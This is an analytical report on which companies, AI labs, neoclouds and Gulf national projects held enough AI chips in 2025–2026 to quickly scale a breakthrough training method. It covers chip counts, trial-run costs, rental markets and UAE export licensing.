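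Pilz and colleagues state that this picture assumes every developer gets the new method at the same time, spends a constant amount on compute, and can use only models it has trained itself. Equal access is the most doubtful assumption in a sprint, because the discoverer will usually start first and may be the only developer to benefit until rivals learn the method. Constant spending is also unlikely, since a lab with a much better method has a strong reason to put more of its compute into using it. Pilz and colleagues expect both departures to favour the largest investors. Departures from the third assumption could instead help smaller investors, because if a leading developer releases its model's parameters, others can get the capability without a training run.

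They also say that small developers can close the gap when a model is already about as good at a task as it can usefully be. The leader's extra chips then add little, while the access effect continues, so the others catch up. Their example is the recognition of handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99 per cent in the early 2000s. A general AI system has no such obvious ceiling, although particular uses of it may.

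The tenfold example also assumes that the method works equally well at every scale, but some methods don't. Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output, mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper. Epoch AI contrasts it with DeepSeek's changes to the architecture of its V3 model, which should improve even the largest models. A breakthrough like distillation would let many developers get close to the old frontier, but it wouldn't help anyone sprint beyond it.

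### Methods that reward much larger runs

A breakthrough could instead help only large runs, letting them keep improving past the point where the old method stalled. This kind would matter most if pretraining had stopped yielding returns, as some researchers feared in late 2024. Holders of 3,000 or 30,000 chips would gain nothing from it.

If the method became useful only at 10²⁸ FLOP, a 90-day run would need 3.2 million H100s. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said OpenAI's next model would train on 400,000 GPUs, though Infobae notes he gave no start date or duration. If these are Blackwell chips, they would match about a million H100s and perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. A 10²⁸ FLOP run would take them more than nine months in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half that in 8-bit.

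Two or three large holders could pool their chips, but they would have to agree on who got the model. Otherwise they would have to build new sites, which is slow. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a model and deploying it. So a method of this kind would leave at most a handful of holders able to sprint, and perhaps none until new sites opened.

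### Methods that suit the installed chips poorly

The chip table assumes the new method runs about as efficiently on existing hardware as today's training does. A method that needs much more memory, or constant communication between distant chips, would get less useful computation from the same hardware.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks is a mild case of this, because so much of it is inference. Epoch AI has an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once in such work, with 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens per request. On this index, one GB300, Nvidia's newest Blackwell product, equals eight of the company's older H200s, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The GB300's advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller.

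By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for this kind of inference but only 50 per cent of its peak compute. Per unit of peak compute, they could do about 2.7 times as much of this inference as the average of all other chips. At that ratio, a holder with 300,000 H100e of older chips could do as much as one with about 110,000 H100e of Blackwell. Some other chips do better than that average, including Google's TPU v7, which supplied another 14 per cent of the capacity.

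The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it on Kimi K3, an open model from China, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput, so the exact ratio is doubtful. But a method that relied heavily on long-context inference would clearly favour whoever had bought chips most recently, and some holders that look large in H100e would not have enough compute for a sprint.

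In an extreme case, the method would run so badly on every installed chip that it needed a new chip design. No one could then sprint, and holders of the millions of chips already in data centres would have little advantage beyond money and power connections they could use for the next generation of chips. A developer might still find a way to adapt the method to ordinary GPUs, and would have a very strong incentive to try.

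### Freeing the chips and joining them

A sprint takes longer than its final run because the holder first has to free the chips. A lab can stop its own research jobs within days, since training software regularly saves its progress and can resume later. Moving customers off chips takes longer and loses revenue, and a holder that rents out its chips may have to wait out a notice period of 90 days or more.

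A sprint would be harder for anyone starting without chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that cloud companies would often rent a customer hundreds or a few thousand GPUs for weeks or months, almost at once. Amazon, for example, let users reserve 512 GPUs for an initial two weeks. Renting has since become more expensive. At the rate used for the table, 1,000 rented H100s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, a thousandth of Astra's estimated total. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs took about half a year, and building a new data centre for hundreds of thousands took one to two years. xAI built Colossus exceptionally fast, but it still took 122 days, longer than the 90-day window.

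The freed chips then have to work on a single job, and pretraining needs a fast network between them. The simplest solution is to use one site, but few are big enough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* analysis covered sites with a combined 5.2 million H100e in operation at the end of March 2026. At most 16 of them could have held the 320,000 H100e needed for a 10²⁷ run, and the real number was certainly lower because the biggest sites were much larger than that. The analysis covered only about a quarter of the world's compute, but Epoch AI had looked for the largest sites first.

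A holder can also link several sites, as Google did in 2023 to train its first Gemini Ultra model. The sites work on different batches of data and combine their results before each update. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one site has to send about two terabytes per exchange. At ten terabits a second, the transfer would take 1.6 seconds, which is tolerable if each update takes much longer. Over a link a hundred times slower, it would take nearly three minutes, and the chips would be idle during that time unless the developer could exchange less data or exchange it less often.

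A company that already has fast links between its sites can start at once, while one that has to lay fibre may miss the whole window. SpaceX's trouble in linking Colossus 1 to campuses only ten miles away suggests that connecting even nearby sites can cause delays. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because chips at each one can generate attempts independently, then send the results to a single site that updates the model. Holders whose chips are scattered over many medium-sized sites could therefore use a method built mostly on reinforcement learning.

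### What trial runs cost

Infobae gives an estimate of $500 million to $1 billion for Astra's training, based on $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. Before using a new method in a run this expensive, most developers would train a series of smaller models to check that the gains hold up as the models grow. A method that helps a small model may stop helping, or make training unstable, in one a hundred times larger.

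Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that such experiments are essential before a lab commits to a long pretraining run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article describes Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens when the recipe isn't good enough. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements other labs had made, though it may have fallen short for other reasons.

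Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of released models. This nine-to-one ratio of other spending to final runs greatly overstates what it takes to test one method, because the $5 billion also paid for basic research, synthetic data and projects unconnected to any released model. If the ratio did apply, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would need 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP of experiments first, and nobody could finish in 90 days.

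In an invented but plausible schedule, a lab preparing a 10²⁷ FLOP training run might first do a hundred trials at 10²⁴ FLOP, ten at 10²⁵ and three at 10²⁶. The trials would use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, half as much as the final run, and take about six weeks on 320,000 H100s. The three largest account for 60% of that compute, so the length of the schedule depends mainly on how close to full size the lab tests.

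Researchers disagree about how much compute a sprint needs. Some argue that AI progress depends on "near-frontier" experiments, such as those using one per cent of a lab's compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that developers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller ones. Over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If these had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and according to Forethought it didn't.

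That is fair evidence that small experiments can advance research over years, but weaker evidence about a sprint, where a lab has to decide within weeks whether one unfamiliar method will work at full scale. Much of the progress of the past decade came from refining methods that many labs had already tested at large scale. A lab under pressure from rivals might still skip the largest trials and accept a higher chance of wasting the full-scale run.

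Followers also need fewer experiments. Epoch AI points out that a rival that learns which version worked can copy it for a fraction of the cost, because the discoverer has already paid for the failed attempts. A follower might therefore be ready for its final run after two or three confirming trials, so starting late would set it back by less time than the discoverer had spent.

### The final run and the total time

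A lab with 320,000 H100s at one site might need about 20 weeks: one to free the chips, six for the trials and 13 for a 10²⁷ FLOP run. Some of these stages can overlap, because small trials can begin before the whole cluster is free. Hardware failures and restarts would add time, as would any safety testing before the lab used the model.

More chips can make a sprint faster as well as larger. With 640,000 H100s, the same final run would take six and a half weeks instead of 13. The trials would speed up less, because each round depends on the results of the previous one and small models can't efficiently use hundreds of thousands of chips. Even if the trials still took six weeks, the lab would finish in under 14 weeks.

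A firm or state with 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, which is too slow for a sprint. If the new method were ten times as efficient, it could match the old frontier with a final run of about 29 days. A lab that started the same run at the same time with 640,000 H100s could finish in less than five days.

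## Hyperscalers, frontier labs and neoclouds

At the end of 2025, Google had enough working chips for ten simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP each. Epoch AI estimates that the company owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, of which about 3.4 million were in operation, and each run would need 320,000. But Google had rented many of those chips to customers and was using many others for its own products. How quickly a firm could scale a new method also depends on its existing commitments for its chips, whether its staff could run a frontier training effort, and who could stop it.

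### Google and Meta

About three quarters of Google's compute comes from its TPUs. To estimate DeepMind's share, Epoch AI took the statement by Alphabet, Google's parent company, that about half of its compute serves the cloud business, and guessed how much of each half went to DeepMind. Its median figures imply roughly this division:

| Use of Google's chips at the end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
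| DeepMind's research and consumer products | 970,000 |
| DeepMind's models for cloud customers | 600,000 |
| Chips and other models for cloud customers | 1.1 million |
| Advertising and Google's other products | 740,000 |

Google could switch DeepMind's research chips to a new method at once. It could also take chips from advertising and its other products without breaking a contract, but those products earn most of its money. The chips it rents to outside customers would be the hardest to free. Anthropic's main contract with Google, for example, runs until 2033.

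Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share of Google's compute could be anywhere from a third to two thirds, and some evidence suggests the upper half of that range. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 per cent of Google's compute. That would be nearly 1.4 million H100e, not counting the chips that serve Google's Gemini models to users. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement about its cloud business.

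Very few outsiders could stop Google from scaling a new method quickly. It owns the chips and employs the researchers, so no cloud provider can cut off its compute. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres out of operating cash, so lenders have little influence over them. Apart from governments, the people who could block Google are mostly inside Alphabet: its managers, its board, and its two founders, who hold a majority of the votes.

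Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had 1.7 million in operation, according to Epoch AI. Its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, used about half of the operating compute. Most of the rest ran the recommendation models that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Meta has no cloud division, so reassigning compute would have displaced few outside customers.

Meta could have freed about 800,000 H100e by shutting down its recommendation systems, but those systems support an advertising business that earns more than $200 billion a year. If worse recommendations reduced that revenue by just 5 per cent for one quarter, Meta would lose about $2.5 billion. The freed chips would also include AMD chips, which supply about a fifth of Meta's compute and would be hard to combine with Nvidia's in one training run.

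Meta's researchers have a weaker record than Google's. In 2024 they trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, one of the largest runs known at the time. But Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, the model from the largest training run it disclosed in 2025. It then recruited heavily from other labs and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the company's votes, so he could order a rapid scale-up without anyone else's agreement.

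### Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Microsoft owned just under 3.5 million H100e, second to Google, while Amazon owned about 2.5 million and Oracle just over 1 million.

Oracle's million H100e would be enough for three 10²⁷ FLOP runs, but Oracle could do very little with them itself. The four larger hyperscalers all have divisions that develop large AI models, according to Epoch AI, while Oracle is known only as a supplier to other developers. To use a much better training method, Google would only have to move chips internally, while Oracle would have to persuade a tenant to give up its chips and then hire people who could use them. Even Meta, which already had a lab when it began its hiring drive in 2025, was still behind a year later.

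A tenant could still use Oracle's chips to scale a new method quickly. OpenAI rents Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, where it reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra, and could run one there without Oracle needing to understand the method.

Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, but both seem to be well behind the leading labs. Epoch AI judged in early 2026 that the labs at Google and Meta were much more advanced than those at Microsoft and Amazon, and presumably used much more compute. Its estimates of lab compute, published that September, covered five top developers and left both companies out. This doesn't establish how large the gap is, and Epoch AI said in its May analysis that it knew little about the scale of either company's effort and that both might have a lot of compute.

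Both companies also rent chips to large customers. Amazon had deployed about 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have been using around 58 per cent of that capacity. Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI and also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Serving those customers may have used up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet, or about 435,000 H100e. Microsoft probably decides what those chips do, and since April 2026 it has not had to share the revenue with OpenAI. It could therefore free a frontier-size cluster by turning away its own customers, but this would help only if its researchers could use the cluster.

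### The five leading labs

Epoch AI's lab estimates cover all the compute that each developer uses for research, training and serving models, whoever owns the chips.

| Lab | H100e, December 2025 (median) | 90% range | H100e, December 2024 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 0.39 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.42 million |
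| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 0.21 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 0.25 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 0.20 million |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because almost all its compute was at two sites that the company has described in detail. Even so, its median is 635,000 in Epoch AI's documentation and 615,000 in the launch post.

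These uncertainties hardly affect how many labs could carry out a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The run requires 320,000 H100e, and every lab had at least that many even at the low end of its estimated range. A year earlier, by the median estimates, only OpenAI and DeepMind had enough chips, and they would have needed most of their fleets.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent labs, kept growing quickly in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips give more compute per dollar, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple. A three- to fourfold increase would bring it to 5 to 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by then. For Anthropic, which had an estimated 1.4 gigawatts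 at the end of 2025, that would be about a fourfold increase in power alone.

SpaceXAI may have gained very little compute, even though its parent company's fleet more than doubled. By September, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* (2026) reports, citing SpaceX's prospectus, that the first Anthropic deal covered about 325,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 GPUs, equal to 280,000 H100e. If the other 95,000 GPUs in the deal were Blackwells, they would add 240,000 H100e. Google's rental of 110,000 GPUs from October takes about 280,000 H100e more.

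That leaves SpaceXAI with around 600,000 H100e, almost exactly what it had at the end of 2025. The figure could be lower, because Anthropic's payments have more than doubled since the first deal, or higher, because SpaceX has kept adding chips. Musk expects to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), but he has not committed to a split between tenants and his own lab.

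### What OpenAI could free by cutting service

At the end of 2025, OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and serving users, with about 870,000 H100e for each. The research half could have completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 33 days, or performed 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. OpenAI would have needed to divert compute from users only for a larger or faster run.

Halving OpenAI's service would have freed another 435,000 H100e and raised the 90-day total to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Shutting down service completely would have raised it to 5.4 × 10²⁷, only twice what its research chips could have done alone.

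If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and still uses half of it to serve users, service will take about $6.25 billion of compute per quarter. Halving that would redirect about $3.1 billion worth. OpenAI would still have to pay for the redirected chips, because it mostly rents on long contracts, so its loss would be the revenue they had been earning.

If OpenAI earned nearly seven dollars per dollar of serving compute, as Anthropic does, it would lose about $21 billion in revenue in the quarter. It probably earns less, because many of its roughly one billion users pay nothing. At a gross margin of 40 per cent, the bottom of the range that Epoch AI considers for Anthropic, it would lose about $5 billion, which is still at least five times the estimated cost of training GPT-6 Astra.

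OpenAI could reduce the loss by limiting its free users first. They bring in little money, although some would switch to a competitor and might not return. It could also lower the usage limits on paid plans. In Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026), Sheetal Lalwani, a co-founder of the Indian payments company Juspay, says AI companies have already cut subscription allowances to a fifth of their peak.

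With 5.2 million H100e at the end of 2026, OpenAI would have 2.6 million for research if it still split its chips evenly between research and serving. A 10²⁸ FLOP run lasting 90 days needs 3.2 million, so OpenAI would have to divert about a quarter of its serving chips. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could connect that many chips across its sites.

### What landlords could do to a lab

The suppliers that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle interrupt a sprint by taking their chips back. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. SemiAnalysis describes five-year contracts as typical in this market, and a supplier would have to break such a contract to take its chips back early. If one did, the chips from the other suppliers would keep running.

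Anthropic depends more heavily on one supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025. If Amazon cut off access, Anthropic might still have enough chips for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but it would lose much of its capacity to do research and serve customers. Amazon would lose a contract worth at least $110 billion.

SpaceX has the clearest right to interrupt a tenant's use of its compute, though its notice period is long enough for a three-month training run. Musk described the original Anthropic agreement as a 180-day lease, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).

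Anthropic is trying to rely less on cloud providers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centres run by other companies. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November filing listed about $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public that month. Investors could therefore restrict its growth by refusing it more money, but this would be a slow way to stop a three-month training run.

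DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI rely on their parent companies, rather than outside providers, for most of their chips. The parent companies can give them more compute, or take it away and sell it to someone else, as SpaceX has done.

### Neoclouds

A neocloud buys or leases chips, mostly from Nvidia, and rents them to other companies. Some neoclouds, including the Australian company Iren, began as bitcoin miners and used their existing sites and power connections to enter the AI business.

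CoreWeave is the largest neocloud. CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September, double the amount at the start of the year. If it had as much compute per watt as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, this would be about 1.5 million H100e. It had contracts for 4.6 gigawatts in total, but the remaining 2.9 gigawatts will need chips, and in many cases buildings, before anyone can train a model there. It expected to have just over 1.85 gigawatts active by the end of December, and the extra 150 megawatts could run about 70,000 Blackwell GPUs.

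CoreWeave has promised much of its capacity to a few customers. Two of them supplied 65 per cent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI says these were almost certainly Microsoft (45 per cent) and OpenAI (20 per cent). Microsoft's share was down from 72 per cent in 2025. OpenAI signed contracts worth $22 billion with CoreWeave in 2025, and Meta signed one worth $14.2 billion. By the end of September 2026, CoreWeave's customers had committed to about $132.5 billion of future purchases, or more than six years of revenue at the annual rate the company expected to reach in December.

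Nebius, based in Amsterdam, had 4 gigawatts of contracted power at the end of September and hoped to reach 5 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). It had delayed some new capacity until the first half of 2027. Its customers had committed to $38.7 billion of purchases, at least eleven times the revenue it expected for all of 2026.

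Nscale has committed two European sites to Microsoft. Computer Weekly's *Neoclouds* reports about 12,600 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for Sines, Portugal, and about 23,000 for Loughton, England, which should open in early 2027. These would be roughly 32,000 and 58,000 H100e. Epoch AI lists Lambda among the other major neoclouds and says there are dozens more, but it has no complete breakdown of their chips. Crusoe is best known for developing the Abilene campus, where Oracle supplies the chips and OpenAI uses them.

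The neoclouds' engineers can keep tens of thousands of GPUs working on one job, a rare and valuable skill. But their customers design the models and training methods, so a neocloud that learned of a breakthrough would, like Oracle, need researchers to scale it.

It would also need its lenders and customers to cooperate. CoreWeave has about $47 billion of debt, and its interest costs in the third quarter were four times its operating income, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Customer contracts secure some of its loans, so breaking a large one to take back the chips could also cause trouble with lenders. Customers are also paying for more of the equipment in advance. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. Nebius's customers paid more in advance than the company had to spend to fulfil their contracts,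 according to CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026).

Most neocloud chips therefore already count towards the compute that Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and other tenants control. The neoclouds could add new participants to a race only if they had enough spare capacity for a firm or government without a large fleet of its own.

### Could a newcomer rent 30,000 chips within weeks?

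One version of the dispersed-compute argument assumes that a newcomer with money could rent 30,000 recent chips in one place within weeks. In November 2026, at least one offer came close. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* (2026). SpaceX was looking for a new tenant, with delivery in early 2027, at about $5 per GPU-hour, which was about 23 per cent below the market price for an H200 at the time.

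At that price, 30,000 H200s would cost about $324 million for 90 days. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so the cluster would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of Astra's estimated total, but a newcomer with a method ten times as efficient could use the cluster to approach the old frontier.

The offer supports the claim about quantity and location, but only partly supports the rest. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, so it is only loosely "recent". Early 2027 could have meant a wait of five weeks or four months. Once SpaceX found a tenant, the next newcomer would need another cluster of that size.

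Blackwell chips would be faster but more expensive. SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay. At the new price, 30,000 Blackwells would cost between $650 million and $780 million for 90 days and perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting 100,000, as many as OpenAI used for Astra, would cost at least $2.2 billion. The price cut was for small clusters, so it doesn't show that SpaceX had 30,000 Blackwells available at one site.

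Other suppliers seemed to have much less to offer. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said he could sell all the company's capacity to waiting customers but was holding some back. He didn't say how much. CoreWeave may have been waiting for higher prices. It had raised them by 25 per cent in July and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). A newcomer running 30,000 Blackwells would need about 63 megawatts, around two fifths of what CoreWeave expected to add in the last quarter of 2026. Other customers had presumably already reserved most of that new capacity.

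Money alone doesn't secure GPUs quickly. Indian start-ups with funding and free cloud credits were waiting three to four months for them, according to Rediff, and Juspay's suppliers told it to expect a wait of three to six months. One investor said a three-year commitment was a better way to get capacity. Such a commitment for 30,000 H200s would cost $3.9 billion at SpaceX's price. At Nebius, more than 90 per cent of the contract value signed in the third quarter included a prepayment, according to Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026).

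H200 rental prices had also risen 160 per cent since January, and B200 prices 120 per cent, according to data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. These increases make a large unused supply unlikely, though SpaceX's price cuts suggest that the shortage may have been easing by late November.

Some AI start-ups were also quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved but didn't need, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes companies such as Ornn, which find start-ups short-term capacity at neoclouds and data centres. These channels could probably supply a new entrant's early experiments, but 300 chips at each of a hundred sites would not make a cluster that could pretrain a large model.

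In late 2026, a newcomer with several hundred million dollars and a good reputation might have rented 30,000 older chips in one place within one to four months. The evidence doesn't support the same claim for Blackwells, or for several newcomers at once. The 30,000 chips would have provided only about a twentieth of the H100e that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading labs by compute, used a year earlier.

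### The firms compared

The table gives H100e at the end of 2025 unless it shows another date. Some chips appear twice, once for the owner and once for the tenant, so the rows don't add up to a total. The last column leaves out governments.

| Firm | Chips | Main commitments | Frontier training team | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million owned, 3.4 million in operation; DeepMind used 1.6 million | Cloud customers, advertising and other products | Yes | Its management, board and founders |
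| Meta | 2.3 million owned, 1.7 million in operation; its lab used 1.0 million | Recommendation systems | Yes, but behind the leaders | Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million owned | OpenAI, other cloud customers, own products | Trains its own models, but well behind | Its management and board; tenants for the chips they rent |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million owned | Anthropic, other cloud customers, own products | Trains its own models, but well behind | Its management and board; tenants for the chips they rent |
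| Oracle | Just over 1 million owned | OpenAI and other tenants | None known | Its tenants |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million, nearly all rented | About half serves users | Yes | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, each for part of the fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million, nearly all rented | Customers, research and training | Yes | Amazon and Google; SpaceX, after notice |
| SpaceX | 1.4 million owned in September 2026; perhaps 0.6 million left for SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI | Yes, but many staff have left | Musk; tenants until their notice ends |
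| CoreWeave | 1.7 GW in September 2026, perhaps 1.5 million | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and others | No | Its customers and lenders |
| Nebius | 4 GW contracted in September 2026, not all of it active | $38.7 billion of customer contracts | None known | Customers who have paid in advance |
| Nscale | About 32,000 planned at Sines and 58,000 at Loughton | Microsoft | None known | Microsoft |

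## The Gulf and other national projects

Governments outside the United States and China have announced many gigawatts of AI data centres, but most of this capacity doesn't exist yet. The largest plans are in the Gulf, where American companies will run or rent much of what the states build. Europe and Asia have smaller public machines that their governments control more directly. Nearly all of these projects use American chips.

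### Stargate UAE

In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The first phase, a 1 GW cluster, would be the largest such deployment outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building the cluster, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The partners promised the first 200 MW for 2026, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

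That first part was probably not yet running in mid-November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November, lists the site's current power and compute as zero. It projects 200 MW and 253,000 H100e for 1 December, but the evidence for that date is weak. The newest satellite image is a year old and shows two partly built buildings. Epoch AI estimated the opening date by comparing these buildings with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late.

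Other reports don't settle the matter. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 MW as almost finished and quoted an executive of a state AI company who said work had never stopped. The same month, Andrea Zanon, an adviser on economic strategy, wrote in The National that the first phase's progress was unclear.

If the 200 MW opens as projected, its chips will equal about 1.3 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025. If 2026 adds 2.5 times as much compute as 2025 did, the stock will pass 50 million H100e by the end of the year, and the site's share will fall to about half a per cent. But its chips will be in one place, so they could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 114 days. That is a little too slow for a 90-day sprint, though much faster than any other national project outside the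 United States and China could manage.

The remaining 800 MW is much less certain. Epoch AI found no clear evidence of further buildings in November 2025, and its median estimate is that the site will reach the full gigawatt in January 2028. By then the site would hold about 2 million H100e, because later buildings would use newer chips. The other 4 GW of the campus is still only planned, according to Zanon.

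Electricity is a smaller obstacle in the UAE than in most countries, although Zanon calculates that the campus's first gigawatt, at full load, would use almost three times as much as all the country's data centres did in 2025. The whole campus would increase national consumption by a quarter. State companies are building a 1 GW gas plant to supply data centres and a solar and battery project that should deliver another gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

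### How many chips have arrived, and who will use them

In November 2025, the United States approved the sale to G42 of about 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, roughly equivalent to 88,000 H100e. The first shipment of advanced chips reached the UAE in May 2026, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said more were on the way but gave no number.

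Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that the 35,000 chips were what G42 needed to deliver the first phase of the campus. That seems too few for 200 MW. The research firm TrendForce estimates that a server with 72 of these chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 MW could run about 100,000 of them, as The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reports. The 35,000 chips would use less than 70 MW. The first phase may open partly empty, unless the American partners bring their own chips or G42 has bought more since the export rules loosened in July.

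Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI will use them. If so, under the 90-day test, OpenAI would control the chips unless its contract lets G42 take them back quickly. But OpenAI may not be the only user. Semafor reported that G42 planned to use its 35,000 chips for hyperscalers, developers of AI agents, and customers in energy, health care and the analysis of maps and satellite data.

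In May 2025, Reuters described a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. Epoch AI also cites reported agreements for 100,000 chips a year, for G42, Oracle or both. At that rate, finishing Stargate UAE would take years, because the remaining 800 MW could hold about 240,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs if each used as much power as Saudi Arabia's plans assume. Either G42's allowance will have to grow or American companies will own a large part of the cluster.

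American companies already had chips elsewhere in the UAE. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there and licences for another 60,400. Together these would equal about 26,000 H100e.

### What the American licences allow

The 2025 approval came with conditions. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026), G42 had to give security assurances and set up a Regulated Technology Environment, the two governments' term for a system of safeguards under joint oversight. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

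In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers export controls, dropped the licence requirement for selected buyers. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

| Recipient in the UAE | Limits on the approval |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and organisations that receive government grants |
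| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or win a new approval |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Includes their subsidiaries |

The list doesn't include Anthropic or Aleria, an Emirati company that agreed in March 2026 to buy infrastructure based on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Unlisted companies can ask for approval, and the Commerce Department has to decide within 30 days. MGX, an Emirati investment company, still needs licences, but the bureau has promised to look favourably on its applications.

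The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved, though intermediaries need not be, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains. This requirement also covers transfers within the UAE, so G42 couldn't legally transfer its chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. But the text appears to let it transfer them to an Emirati ministry, because government agencies are approved recipients. Separate restrictions on end uses, such as weapons programmes, and any conditions attached to the original licences would still apply.

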